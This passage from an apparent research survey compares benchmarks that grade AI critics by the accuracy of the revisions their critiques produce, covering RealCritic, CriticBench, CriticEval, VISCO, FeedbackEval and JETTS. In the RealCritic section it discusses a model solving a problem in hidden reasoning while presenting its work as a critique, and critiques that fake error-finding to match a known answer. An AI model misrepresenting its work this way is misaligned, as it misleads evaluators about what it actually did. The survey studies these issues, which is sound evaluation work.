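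Unit tests check only the inputs someone thought to include. If the only test for a speed calculator is 180 km in 2.5 hours, a program that always prints 72 will pass. Tests can also be faulty. Xie and colleagues cut their training set from 26,443 programming problems to 18,820, partly because some had malformed tests.

A pass-or-fail mark also hides partial progress. In the infrastructure experiment, a file had to pass three checks in turn. Repair reduced failures at the first check from 27 to 8 and at the second from 19 to 7, but failures at the third rose from 9 to 14. Some files had probably improved enough to reach the last check but failed there, so they scored 0 both before and after the repair.

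Some apparent repairs don't correct a mistake. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't read it, so a reviser could get credit just for writing the same answer more clearly. Time and length limits cause a similar problem. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus attempted 1,319 mathematics problems, 650 of its first attempts and 546 of its second attempts reached the length limit before the reasoning was complete. Some of its 27 repairs may have come from finishing within the limit rather than from finding a mistake.

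The answer key may also be wrong. *JAMMEval* (2026) describes a cleanup of Japanese benchmarks that ask questions about images. The cleanup fixed incorrect keys and replaced ambiguous questions, after which models' accuracy rose and their scores generally varied less from run to run. Incorrect keys especially distort correction scores when the initial answers come from a strong model. If the model scores 95% against the key, many of the remaining 5% may be correct answers marked as wrong. A critic that rightly leaves those answers alone will have a low repair rate.

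## The RealCritic benchmark

In January 2025 Tang and colleagues released RealCritic, a benchmark that scores critiques by whether they lead to correct revisions. Of the 2024 models they tested, only OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models to reason at length before replying, improved its own answers by critiquing them. But its improvement comes from two datasets where its starting scores look implausibly low. In RealCritic, the same model also writes both the critique and the correction, which makes it hard to tell good critiquing from good problem solving.

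### The initial answers

The benchmark contains 2,093 initial answers to questions from eight datasets. Five cover math: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competitions), College Math, Minerva Math (problems from the sciences) and OlympiadBench. The other three are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge (school level), GPQA (graduate level) and MMLU-STEM. About half of the initial answers are correct, so a critic that leaves every answer unchanged scores about 50%.

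Tang and colleagues took the wrong answers from stronger models and the correct ones from weaker models. This should make the critic's job harder, and a critic that judges answers by how polished they are will often be wrong. A strong model's mistakes are usually less obvious, and a weak model may reach the right answer through clumsy reasoning that prompts false objections.

The choice probably makes the questions with wrong initial answers harder than those with correct ones, because strong models tend to fail on hard questions and weak models tend to succeed on easy ones. A critic that ignored the initial answers and solved every question itself would therefore change few correct answers to wrong ones, but it would also correct few of the wrong answers.

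### The prompt and the three modes

The prompt asks the model to critique the initial answer step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correction. The mark depends on whether the correction reaches the right final answer. Tang and colleagues use three modes:

- In self-critique, the baseline is the accuracy of the model's own answers before the critique, which they call its direct score.
- In cross-critique, the model critiques the benchmark's initial answers, so the baseline is 50%.
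- In repeated critique, the model critiques its latest correction and corrects it again, for several rounds.

### One model in both roles

The model writes the critique and the correction in a single output, with no fixed reviser, so the score mixes critiquing with problem solving.

In the train problem, suppose one model writes "Wrong, recheck the division", then divides 180 by 2.5 itself and gets 74. Another writes "Wrong, the units should be m/s", ignores its own remark and gets 72 km/h. The first model scores 0 and the second scores 1, even though the first critique is better and would probably have led a competent reviser to 72.

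A critique in this setup also doesn't have to be clear to other readers. The model that wrote "there is a problem in step 3" may already have worked out what the problem is and can fix it, while a person or another model would see only that sentence. A high RealCritic score is therefore weak evidence that a model's critiques would help another reader.

This design usefully measures critiquing and revising together, which is the skill that matters in the many systems where a model revises its own work. Researchers also don't have to choose a separate model to do the revising.

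Tang and colleagues argue that the benchmark measures more than problem solving, because o1-mini was far ahead of the other models at critique even though their direct scores were comparable. Other evidence suggests that a model can be better than another at one of these skills but worse at the other. *ReCrit* (2026) compares ways of training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to revise its answers after criticism. On the chemistry test ChemBench, a standard training method produced better first answers than the paper's own method but worse answers after the critique. A score can therefore reflect more than problem solving, but a combined score doesn't show how much each skill contributed.

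The effect of a critique is easier to isolate when the reviser is fixed. *LEDGE* (2026) uses one model to diagnose what is wrong with a generated image and a separate, fixed editor to change it. At first, 888 of 2,212 images matched their descriptions. With a critic trained on known errors, the editor repaired 420 of the others and damaged 18 of the 888, which raised accuracy from 40.1% to 58.3%. An untrained critic correctly diagnosed only 39% of the failed images, and the same editor damaged 23 good images when following its critiques. Because the editor stayed the same, any difference in the results beyond chance must come from the critics.

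### The check for solving first

Tang and colleagues worded the prompt to discourage models from solving the problem from scratch, and they had a model check outputs for this shortcut. In a sample of 100 outputs, 98% followed the instructions. Tang and colleagues then decided not to require the check, and their released code lists it as optional.

With a sample of 100, the true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 93% to just under 100%. Even at the low end, few models seem to have openly written out a new solution before the critique.

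The check can't detect a solution that the model doesn't show. o1-mini produces hidden reasoning before its visible reply, so it could solve the problem there and then write a critique in the required order. The other models could do something similar within the critique by recalculating each step, though that is also a good way to find a mistake. A correction that follows a critique also may not use it.

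In a later experiment, Tang, Li and colleagues (*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025) generated training data by giving a critic a correct solution alongside the flawed one. Some of the critiques approved every intermediate step, then declared the last one wrong because its answer didn't match the correct solution's. A model that had privately solved the problem could write the same kind of critique. It would pass a check on the order of the output and earn full marks if the correction was right, without locating the error.

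Writing a critique can still help the model that writes it. *Refining Over Resampling* compares refinement with and without a separate critique stage. The critique stage raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than those in RealCritic, from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 competition problems.

### The scores of 2024

In self-critique, only o1-mini's average accuracy rose, by 3.3 points. The largest loss among the other models was 5.1 points. The losses fit the results of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost accuracy on every benchmark when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. They appeared to improve when the experimenters used the answer key to stop them from revising correct answers.

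In cross-critique, every model beat the 50% baseline. The averages ran from 55.1% to 65.6%, with o1-mini again on top.

Models may improve the benchmark's answers but not their own simply because they solve the questions again instead of critiquing the answers. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly could do this and score about 60% in both modes, which would look like a gain of 10 points in cross-critique and no gain in self-critique.

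The open model Qwen2.5-72B may even have done worse than that. In the later paper by Tang and colleagues, it scored 61.7% after critiquing its own answers. RealCritic found that self-critique lowered its accuracy, so its score when answering directly was presumably higher. Its cross-critique score was 57.7%, which is 7.7 points above the baseline but about four points or more below what it could apparently have scored without seeing the initial answers. Reading plausible wrong answers seems to have hurt its accuracy more than reading correct ones helped.

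### o1-mini's starting scores

Self-critique raised o1-mini's accuracy by 24 points on College Math and 19.4 on ARC-Challenge, as The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self-criticism, but OpenAI's o1-mini keeps getting better* reports. On the other six datasets, its accuracy fell by about 2.9 points on average, which is in the same range as the other models' losses across all eight. Those six datasets don't support the article's conclusion that the model usually improves.

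The ARC result is especially strange because o1-mini's direct score was only 68.1% on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) lists ARC scores of 96.0% for GPT-4o, 93.3% for GPT-4o mini and 78.3% for Mistral 7B, a far smaller and weaker model than o1-mini.

RealCritic uses only some of the ARC questions, and these could be harder than usual, but o1-mini did well on them in other modes. According to the later paper, it scored 83.7% when half of the initial answers were correct and 74.9% when all of them were wrong. The released code runs direct solving and cross-critique on the same question files, so these scores should be comparable. Taken literally, the scores mean that o1-mini answered more questions correctly after reading a wrong answer than after reading no answer.

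One possible cause is the program that extracts the final answer from a model's output. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes using both a strict and a flexible extraction method on ARC, because models that reason produce long outputs. Extraction can also fail in the model's favor. In an example from *Refiner* (2024), a model chose option B, but a program marked the answer correct because it found the correct option, C, in a sentence explaining why C was unlikely.

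If the program often failed to parse o1-mini's direct answers, and the critique prompt led to answers it could parse more easily, then many of the apparent repairs corrected only the format. Nobody has established that this happened, and a problem with the direct prompt could have produced the same pattern.

The explanation matters for the claim that critique is a separate skill. If o1-mini's true direct scores on the two datasets were as high as its scores after self-critique, its average direct score would rise by 5.4 points. The models' direct scores would then be less similar than Tang and colleagues thought, and o1-mini's lead at critique might come largely from being better at solving the problems. An error in its direct scores wouldn't affect its cross-critique scores, which don't depend on its direct answers.

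### Repairs and damage

The benchmark also has a version in which every initial answer is wrong, so a model's score on it is its repair rate. The later paper gives scores on both versions for each dataset:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, half correct | o1-mini, half correct | Qwen2.5-72B, all wrong | o1-mini, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.3% | 93.0% | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 83.7% | 80.6% | 74.9% |
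| MATH | 72.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 78.0% |
| College Math | 50.9% | 52.7% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| Minerva Math | 47.1% | 49.8% | 15.7% | 23.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6% | 57.3% | 19.5% | 40.8% |
| MMLU-STEM | 42.1% | 57.9% | 27.4% | 45.5% |
| GPQA | 31.1% | 45.3% | 16.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | 57.7% | 65.7% | 39.7% | 51.6% |

Qwen's average gain on the balanced version comes from the three datasets at the top. On the other five it averages 43.2%. If about half the answers in each dataset are correct, as in the benchmark as a whole, Qwen would have scored higher on those five by leaving the answers unchanged. o1-mini averages 52.6% on the same five. The claim that "all models improve the answers of others" is true on average but not on many of the individual datasets.

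GPQA is the worst case. Even if Qwen repaired none of the wrong answers there, its score of 31.1% means it changed at least 38% of the correct answers to wrong ones. Both models also repaired less than 33% of the wrong GPQA answers, the share they could have repaired by guessing among the remaining options, so they must have endorsed many of them. Tang and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and often saw it in Qwen's critiques of difficult mathematics.

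The averages also allow a rough estimate of the damage rate. If half of the answers are correct and critics repair wrong answers equally often in both versions, the earlier identity gives:

damage rate = 1 + repair rate − 2 × balanced score

This comes to 24% for Qwen and 20% for o1-mini. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the wrong answers in the balanced version seem to come from harder questions, which would make repairs there rarer than the formula assumes.

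Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen on critiques that had led to valid corrections. Its repair rate rose from 39.7% to 50.0%, close to o1-mini's, but its estimated damage rate stayed about the same, at 26%. The benefit therefore depends on the initial answers. It was 10.3 points when all the answers were wrong, 4.4 points on the balanced version, and only 1.2 points on answers Qwen had written before the training.

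The mix of correct and wrong initial answers can also reverse a ranking. On the balanced version in the original paper, Qwen2.5-Math scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, and Llama 3.1 scored lower than both. When all the initial answers were wrong, Llama 3.1 led with 41.5%, followed by Qwen2.5-72B with 39.7% and Qwen2.5-Math with 37.5%. Llama apparently corrected more wrong answers than the other two but also spoiled more correct ones. With about 2,000 answers, the gaps of about two points between adjacent models could be chance, but the four-point gap between Llama and Qwen2.5-Math is less likely to be.

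The evidence suggests that Llama is the best critic of the three for someone who knows that an answer is wrong and wants it fixed. Qwen2.5-Math seems best when the person doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, at least if about half of the answers are correct.

### Repeated critique

The Decoder reports that o1-mini's accuracy rose for three rounds of critique and then leveled off at about 67%. That is only slightly above the 65.6% it reached in a single round of cross-critique. Qwen2.5-72B also kept improving, from a lower level. Llama and Mistral Large stopped improving or got worse after the first round.

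The extra rounds don't separate a model's ability to critique from its ability to solve problems, because each round gives the same model another chance to do both. A model that keeps making the same mistake will probably also keep approving it, so a plateau could mean that it can't find the remaining errors or that it can't solve the remaining problems.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a stronger model. On a different benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently through repeated refinement but gained less in later rounds.

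### Newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually improved their answers by critiquing and revising them, which is evidence against the rule that models make their own answers worse. Answering, critiquing and revising were separate steps, but the same model did all three, as in RealCritic's self-critique mode. The questions came from two parts of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Across five models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose in 13 of 15 comparisons, and nine of these gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for DeepSeek V3.1, and the two losses were 1.25 points or less.

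*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* also reports gains for reasoning models that revised their own answers. gpt-oss-20b rose from 82.5% to 84.1% on yes-or-no reading questions, and Phi-4-reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3% on questions about inferring causes from correlations.

Accuracy can rise after revision even when the critiques are not good. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 13.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 200 questions, with 22 right at first and 27 after revision. But only five were right both times, so revision made 17 of the 22 correct answers wrong. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, about three questions would have been right both times by chance. The model seems to have replaced its answers almost at random, and the gain was not statistically significant.

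The results look much better when a model can check an answer without solving the problem again. Stav and colleagues also used logic puzzles where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones. On these puzzles the models reconsidered their answers without writing a separate critique. On BBEH, where they did write one, the gains were also larger on tasks whose answers two other models rated as easier to verify. RealCritic's mathematics problems mostly lack such a shortcut, since checking a long derivation usually means redoing much of it.

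There is less evidence on cross-critique by newer models. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) applies essentially the same protocol to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the initial answers and got 23.3% right. A model trained on its own critiques then critiqued and corrected these answers, raising accuracy to 33.3%. When the training critiques came from DeepSeek-R1 instead, accuracy reached 40.0%. Each version made one of the seven correct answers wrong, but the first corrected four of the 23 wrong answers and the second corrected six. The stronger teacher's advantage was therefore only two problems, and because the critic again wrote the corrections, it could have come from better mathematics instead of better critiques.

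## Other benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 that score corrections

CriticBench and CriticEval checked revised answers before RealCritic did. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that both benchmarks did so in a separate stage and did not use the result to grade the critique. This is true of the main scores in both, but CriticBench's correction score measures almost the same thing as RealCritic's. CriticEval also includes a small experiment that isolates the effect of the critiques better than RealCritic does, because it keeps the reviser the same while varying the critiques.

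### Critic and reviser in one model

Besides the verdict task, Lin and colleagues gave each model two other tasks in CriticBench: generation, in which the model answers a question, and correction, in which it receives an initial answer with the model's own critique of it and writes a new answer.

RealCritic's cross-critique mode works in much the same way, except that it combines the critique and the correction in one output. Tang and colleagues mainly changed how the score is interpreted, treating it as a grade for the critique.

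In CriticBench, 48.4% of the initial answers were correct. GPT-4's corrections raised this to 70.0% when its prompt included worked examples. Only three of the other 14 models raised it at all, and none by more than three percentage points. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Lin and colleagues also ran a version in which the models revised only the wrong answers. Comparing the two versions gives each model's repair and damage rates if the revisions of the wrong answers were the same in both. They probably were, because the models generated text without randomness.

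| Model | F1 of verdicts | Correction score | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.0 | 70.0% | 51% | 10% |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 53.7 | 51.3% | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.9 | 51.2% | 25% | 21% |
| Phi-2 | 25.8 | 45.4% | 6% | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 59.9 | 44.8% | 14% | 22% |

Mixtral and GPT-3.5 have nearly the same correction score, but GPT-3.5 corrected more wrong answers than Mixtral and made about twice as many right answers wrong. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 have the same F1, but overall GPT-3.5 improved the answers and Llama 2 made them worse. Phi-2 had the lowest F1 of any model but finished slightly ahead of Llama 2 because it made fewer right answers wrong.

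GPT-4 answered 74.3% of the questions correctly when it worked alone, about four points more than when it read someone else's answer first. The gap was much larger on algorithmic tasks such as counting objects, where GPT-4 scored 94.7% alone and 77.7% after critique and correction. GPT-3.5 dropped from 90.4% to 58.2% on these tasks, which was worse than leaving the initial answers unchanged (66.0%). In coding, GPT-4 did slightly better with an initial answer than without one. Lin and colleagues suggest that wrong answers mislead models more in tasks that depend on small details than in tasks that depend on logic.

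The design can't score a critic that is unable to revise. CriticBench includes two models trained specifically to write critiques, Auto-J and UltraCM, and neither has a correction score. Auto-J's F1 of 65.3 was higher than GPT-3.5's, but the benchmark can't show whether Auto-J's critiques would have led to better answers.

### One set of critiques for every reviser

CriticEval covers nine tasks, including translation, summarization, chat, mathematics and coding, and its test set has 3,608 items. Models of varying ability wrote the initial answers, and people sorted these by quality with help from GPT-4. Lan and colleagues tested 35 models on several skills, including "feedback" (critiquing one answer) and "correction" (revising an answer). GPT-4 grades feedback from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique that counts as an 8. Lan and colleagues check corrections with answer keys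 and unit tests in mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 judges them in the other tasks.

In the main correction results, every model revises from the same critiques, which GPT-4 drafted and people then checked and edited. The correction score therefore measures how well a model uses a good critique, not how well it writes critiques.

Models that revise well are not always good critics. InternLM2-20B scored higher than GPT-3.5 for its critiques (6.03 against 5.21), but only 50.5% of its revisions in mathematics and coding were correct, compared with 64.0% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher than both for its critiques, at 7.84, but 69.7% of its revisions were correct, only about six points more than GPT-3.5. A good critique seems to make up for much of the difference between a strong model and a weaker one.

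Lan and colleagues also replaced the shared critiques with each model's own, and then with nothing at all. The averages over the models were:

| Critique given to the reviser | Mathematics and coding | Other tasks (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-checked | 43.7% | 7.12 |
| The model's own | 13.0% | 5.48 |
| None | 14.4% | 5.16 |

In mathematics and coding, the models did slightly worse with their own critiques than with none. In the other tasks they did slightly better.

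In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for questions about images. Seven models wrote the 1,645 initial answers, of which 502 were wrong. Three computer science students marked each step of the reasoning as right or wrong and explained the mistakes. Each tested model then revised the answers twice, once from the human critiques and once from its own.

The benchmark scores critiques and corrections separately. The critique score combines three F1 scores, for verdicts on the final answer, verdicts on each step, and explanations of the errors. The correction score is the repair rate minus the damage rate. In one of the paper's examples, the model changes its answer for a length *x* from 10.25 to the correct 12.75, which counts towards the repair rate. In another, it correctly answers that two magnets repel each other, then changes its answer to "attract", which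 counts towards the damage rate.

Wu and colleagues call this difference the "correction gain", but it isn't the change in accuracy. A model that corrects 40% of the wrong answers and makes 20% of the right ones wrong has a correction gain of 20, but its accuracy on VISCO would fall by 1.7 points because more than two-thirds of the initial answers are right. The formula's advantage is that the score doesn't depend on the share of initial answers that are wrong, as long as the two rates stay the same.

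| Model | Critique score | Gain with human critiques | Gain with its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.7 | 50.8 | 5.5 |

All 23 models with both results had a positive gain with human critiques, but nine had a negative gain with their own. Wu and colleagues conclude that writing critiques is the bottleneck. This fits GPT-4o and InternVL2-76B well, but not Qwen2-VL-72B, which had a better critique score than InternVL2-76B and still had a negative gain, probably because it revises poorly. Even with human critiques, it gained less than the 7-billion-parameter version. A correction score based on its own critiques would make it look like a worse critic than the smaller version, even though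 its critique score was better.

Some of the advantage of human critiques may come from their verdicts alone, especially on yes-or-no questions. But Wu and colleagues also tested less detailed critiques, and found that human explanations consistently raised the gain beyond that from verdicts alone, while explanations written by models did not.

They then tested a method called LookBack, in which the critic turns each claim in the initial answer into a question and checks it against the image before giving a verdict. GPT-4o's gain rose from 28.8 to 34.9 and Gemini's from 24.9 to 36.4. Each model revised its answers both with and without LookBack, so apart from chance, the increases come from the critiques.

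### Different critiques for the same reviser

Lan and colleagues' finding that critiques with better grades lead to better revisions comes from their small experiment. They gave critiques from three sources to each of two revisers, with these results in mathematics and coding:

| Critiques from | Reviser: InternLM2-20B | Reviser: Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3% | 12.5% |
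| Humans, editing GPT-4's drafts | 50.5% | 42.3% |

Each column is a closed-loop comparison of three critics, published before RealCritic. The critics rank in the same order with both revisers, and that order matches their grades of 2.24, 7.53 and 8.00. But the differences in grade poorly predict the differences in accuracy. With InternLM2 as the reviser, accuracy was three points higher with the critic graded 7.53 than with the one graded 2.24, and another 40 points higher with the critic graded 8.00.

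Part of that jump may be due to Lan and colleagues giving GPT-4 the correct solutions when it drafted the mathematics and coding critiques. Some of these critiques may therefore contain the answer, or at least point to the error with a certainty that the other two critics couldn't have.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of advantage on a larger scale in *FeedbackEval*. They collected 572 Python programming tasks, including 178 bugs from real software projects. For the rest, they made the faulty programs by altering correct code, asking GPT-4o-mini to insert mistakes, or collecting its failed attempts. Five models then tried to repair each program once, and unit tests checked the result.

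Each reviser received six types of feedback in separate runs:

- The test feedback lists the failed tests and the expected results.
- The compiler feedback comes from pylint, a program that looks for errors and bad style without running the code.
- The minimal feedback is always the same sentence: "The code is wrong. Please fix it."
- GPT-4o-mini writes a review without seeing the correct program.
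- GPT-4o-mini writes another review after seeing the correct program.
- The mixed feedback combines all of these except the review written without the solution.

One of the tasks involves a program that checks digital signatures. It passes too many arguments to a function, so it crashes. The feedback led to these repairs:

| Feedback | Content | Repair | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Error message about the number of arguments | Removes the extra argument | Pass |
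| Compiler | Warning about unused arguments | Keeps the original error | Fail |
| Minimal | No details | Makes a superficial change | Fail |
| Review without the solution | Several suggestions about encryption keys and hashes | Adds code to handle exceptions but keeps the original error | Fail |
| Review with the solution | The exact mismatch, and a mistake in how the program loads the key | Fixes both problems | Pass |

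The minimal feedback and both reviews treat the program as faulty, so a verdict score would rate them equally. A judge might well prefer the review without the solution to the minimal feedback because it is long and technical, but running the repaired program shows that neither helped.

The same pattern appears across the benchmark. These are the shares of programs that passed their tests after one repair:

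| Reviser | Minimal | Review without the solution | Review with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 47.3% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6% | 53.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 57.3% | 68.7% |
| GLM-4 | 46.4% | 42.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7% | 43.8% | 59.8% |
| Average | 53.1% | 48.8% | 62.9% |

For every reviser, the review written without the solution was worse than the minimal feedback, a single sentence with no details. The same small model wrote the reviews with and without the solution, so the 14-point difference between them comes from access to the correct program. On bugs from real projects, the review without the solution did about as well as the minimal feedback (43.4% and 43.5%). Its worse overall result comes from the other two sets of tasks, where most of the bugs were artificial.

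Test feedback averaged 57.9%, better than the minimal feedback, but it has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same tests that later check the repair. It therefore reveals part of what the repair must satisfy. Repeating the process helped most when the feedback was good, and the gains usually became small after two or three rounds.

Dai and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure how well models use feedback, so its main scores rate the revisers. Reading the table by column gives a score for each source of feedback. But the benchmark can't rank critics, because GPT-4o-mini is the only model that writes reviews. It also can't measure how often a critic finds fault with a correct program, because every initial program is faulty.

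Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of the experiment with 394 of the Python tasks. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% of the programs with the minimal feedback and 50.2% with the review written without the solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 62.5% and 56.0%, respectively. They reused the original reviews, so their results confirm that these reviews are unhelpful but don't show that a different critic would do equally badly.

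The advantage of test feedback may not extend to other languages. Lalonde and colleagues also tried 50 Java programs with logical errors, and the minimal feedback did at least as well as test feedback on them. The sample is small, and the Java test reports may have been less informative than the Python ones. GPT-4o-mini may also have found the errors easy to fix because another language model had inserted them.

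### Judges scored by the revisions

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes the revised answers part of the critic's score. Its benchmark, JETTS, tests judges, which are models trained to rate answers and explain the ratings. Judges often can't revise an answer themselves, so the model that wrote the initial answer revises it. Every judge works with the same set of revisers, which removes the problem that left Auto-J without a correction score in CriticBench.

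The procedure for one question is:

1. A reviser writes an initial answer, always choosing the most likely next piece of text.
2. The judge rates the answer and writes a critique.
3. The reviser reads both and writes a new answer. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat up to nine times.
4. The judge compares all the answers and picks the best one.
5. An answer key, unit tests or, for some open-ended instructions, another model checks the chosen answer.

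The questions come from eight datasets in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The researchers divide the accuracy of the chosen answers after revision by the accuracy of each of two simpler methods, and the lower ratio is the score. One method keeps the initial answer. In the other, the reviser writes ten separate answers without any critiques, and the judge picks the best.

Suppose 60% of the initial answers are right, 66% are right when the judge picks the best of ten, and 63% are right after revision. The ratios are 63/60 = 1.05 and 63/66 = 0.95, so the judge scores 0.95. Its critiques improved the answers, but less than choosing among separate answers did.

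No judge scored above 1:

| Judge | Skill at picking answers | Revision score |
|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 |

In the middle column, 0 means that the judge's picks are no better than the initial answers, and 1 means that it finds a right answer whenever there is one. Judges that score higher in one column mostly score lower in the other, and Themis, the worst at picking answers, has the best revision score. Themis doesn't necessarily write the best critiques, because the formula compares each judge with its own picks, which sets a higher standard for judges that pick well. In the example, a second judge whose picks reach only 58% and whose critiques raise accuracy to 61% would score 61/60 = 1.02, ranking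 above the first judge even though its critiques helped less.

A judge that approved every initial answer would score about 1, higher than all six judges in the table, if its picks were no better than those initial answers. JETTS is therefore good evidence that these critiques weren't worth the extra computing, but its leaderboard is a poor ranking of critics. Zhou and colleagues also compared the last round's answers with the initial ones, which isolates the effect of the critiques better, and found that the final pick made only a small difference.

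They also read more than 100 revisions to find out what went wrong. Some judges gave high ratings to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, so the reviser had no reason to look for the mistake. Others criticized minor style issues in correct answers, and the reviser sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. When Llama 3.1 8B was the reviser, the judges chose its initial answer more often than any single revision. The judges all date from 2024 and have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

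### Where the results agree and conflict

In every benchmark that compared them, expert critiques led to far better revisions than critiques that models wrote without help. The difference was about 31 points in CriticEval's mathematics and coding tasks, 47 points of correction gain for GPT-4o on VISCO, and 14 points in FeedbackEval. But all the expert critiques drew on the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini was given the correct program, GPT-4 was given the solutions, and the students who annotated VISCO started from labels based on the answer key. The results show that revisers can use good critiques, but not how much of the advantage would remain if the expert had to find the mistake without the answer.

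Results from the benchmarks also agree that a critique can be worse than no critique, or than a bare statement that the answer is wrong. CriticEval's evidence is weak because the difference is only 1.4 points. FeedbackEval's result is more convincing because it holds for all five revisers. However, its critic was weaker than most of them, and following a weaker model's advice may hurt a strong reviser. A stronger critic might well have beaten the minimal feedback.

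Results conflict on whether model critiques help with tasks outside mathematics and coding. They helped slightly in CriticEval, whereas in JETTS the largest losses were in instruction following. Differences in scoring could explain much of the conflict. CriticEval compared revision from a critique with revision without one. JETTS also compared revision from a critique with picking the best of ten answers, which worked especially well for instruction following.

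Benchmarks also disagree about whether correction is easier than critique. In CriticEval, correction had the higher average grade, 7.12 against 4.89. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *MM-CRITIC*, a benchmark of 4,471 answers to questions about images and text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.5 out of 10 for ordinary critiques and 7.8 for what they call correction critiques. Llama 4 Maverick scored 5.9 and 3.0.

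The two benchmarks use the word "correction" for different tasks. Lan and colleagues gave the models a human-checked critique, which made revision easier. Zeng and colleagues had a judge compare the model's text with a reference text, using only answers of low or medium quality. Zeng and colleagues didn't check revised answers against a key, so their score isn't a correction score in the sense used here, and the comparison below leaves it out.

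### The designs compared

Of the benchmarks here, only JETTS and RealCritic count the result of a correction towards the critic's score. Unlike RealCritic, JETTS uses the same revisers for all critics.

| Benchmark | Initial answers | Critic | Reviser | Verifier or judge | Use of the correction result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticBench, Lin and colleagues | Eight models | Tested model | Same model | Answer keys and unit tests | Separate skill |
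| CriticEval, main results, Lan and colleagues | Models of varying ability | GPT-4, edited by people | Tested model | Answer keys and unit tests, or GPT-4 | Separate skill |
| CriticEval, small experiment, Lan and colleagues | Same as above | Two models, or GPT-4 edited by people | Two fixed models | Same as above | Check on the critique grades |
| VISCO, Wu and colleagues | Seven models | Students or tested model | Tested model | Answer keys | Separate skill |
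| FeedbackEval, Dai and colleagues | Altered code, failed attempts by a model, and real bugs | GPT-4o-mini, software tools or a fixed sentence | Five models, each tested with every type of feedback | Unit tests | Score for the reviser, also broken down by feedback type |
| JETTS, Zhou and colleagues | The revisers | Tested judge | Shared set of models | Answer keys, unit tests or a model | Score for the critic, combined with its skill at picking answers |
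| RealCritic, Tang and colleagues | Other models or tested model | Tested model | Same model | Answer keys | Score for the critic |

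## Tasks without an answer key

Essays, summaries and advice have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether the revision is better than the initial answer. Correction scores then make sense only if the judge is more reliable when judging revisions than when judging critiques. People seem to agree more about revisions than critiques. But model judges can favor a revision for its length or style, and they may keep raising their ratings when human readers see no improvement.

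### Substitutes for a verifier

Researchers use judges in several ways:

- The judge compares the revision with the initial answer. The score is the share of revisions it prefers.
- The judge rates both answers separately, for instance from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating of the revisions, or how much it rose.
- The judge checks both answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The score is the share of criteria that the revision meets, usually weighted by importance.

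A rubric comes closest to an answer key. If a patient asks about iron tablets, one criterion might be that the answer warns about stomach trouble. A judge can check for that warning even if it couldn't reliably rate the whole answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used rubrics for medical and scientific questions. A critic that sees the rubric could leak the answer by listing the missing points for the reviser to copy. The critic therefore used the rubric only to choose one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight, then wrote the critique in a separate step without the rubric. A fixed reviser wrote the new answer, and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded it. One round of revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The rubric still helped the critic decide what to criticize, so the critic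 might do worse on questions without a rubric.

### How often a judge prefers the revision

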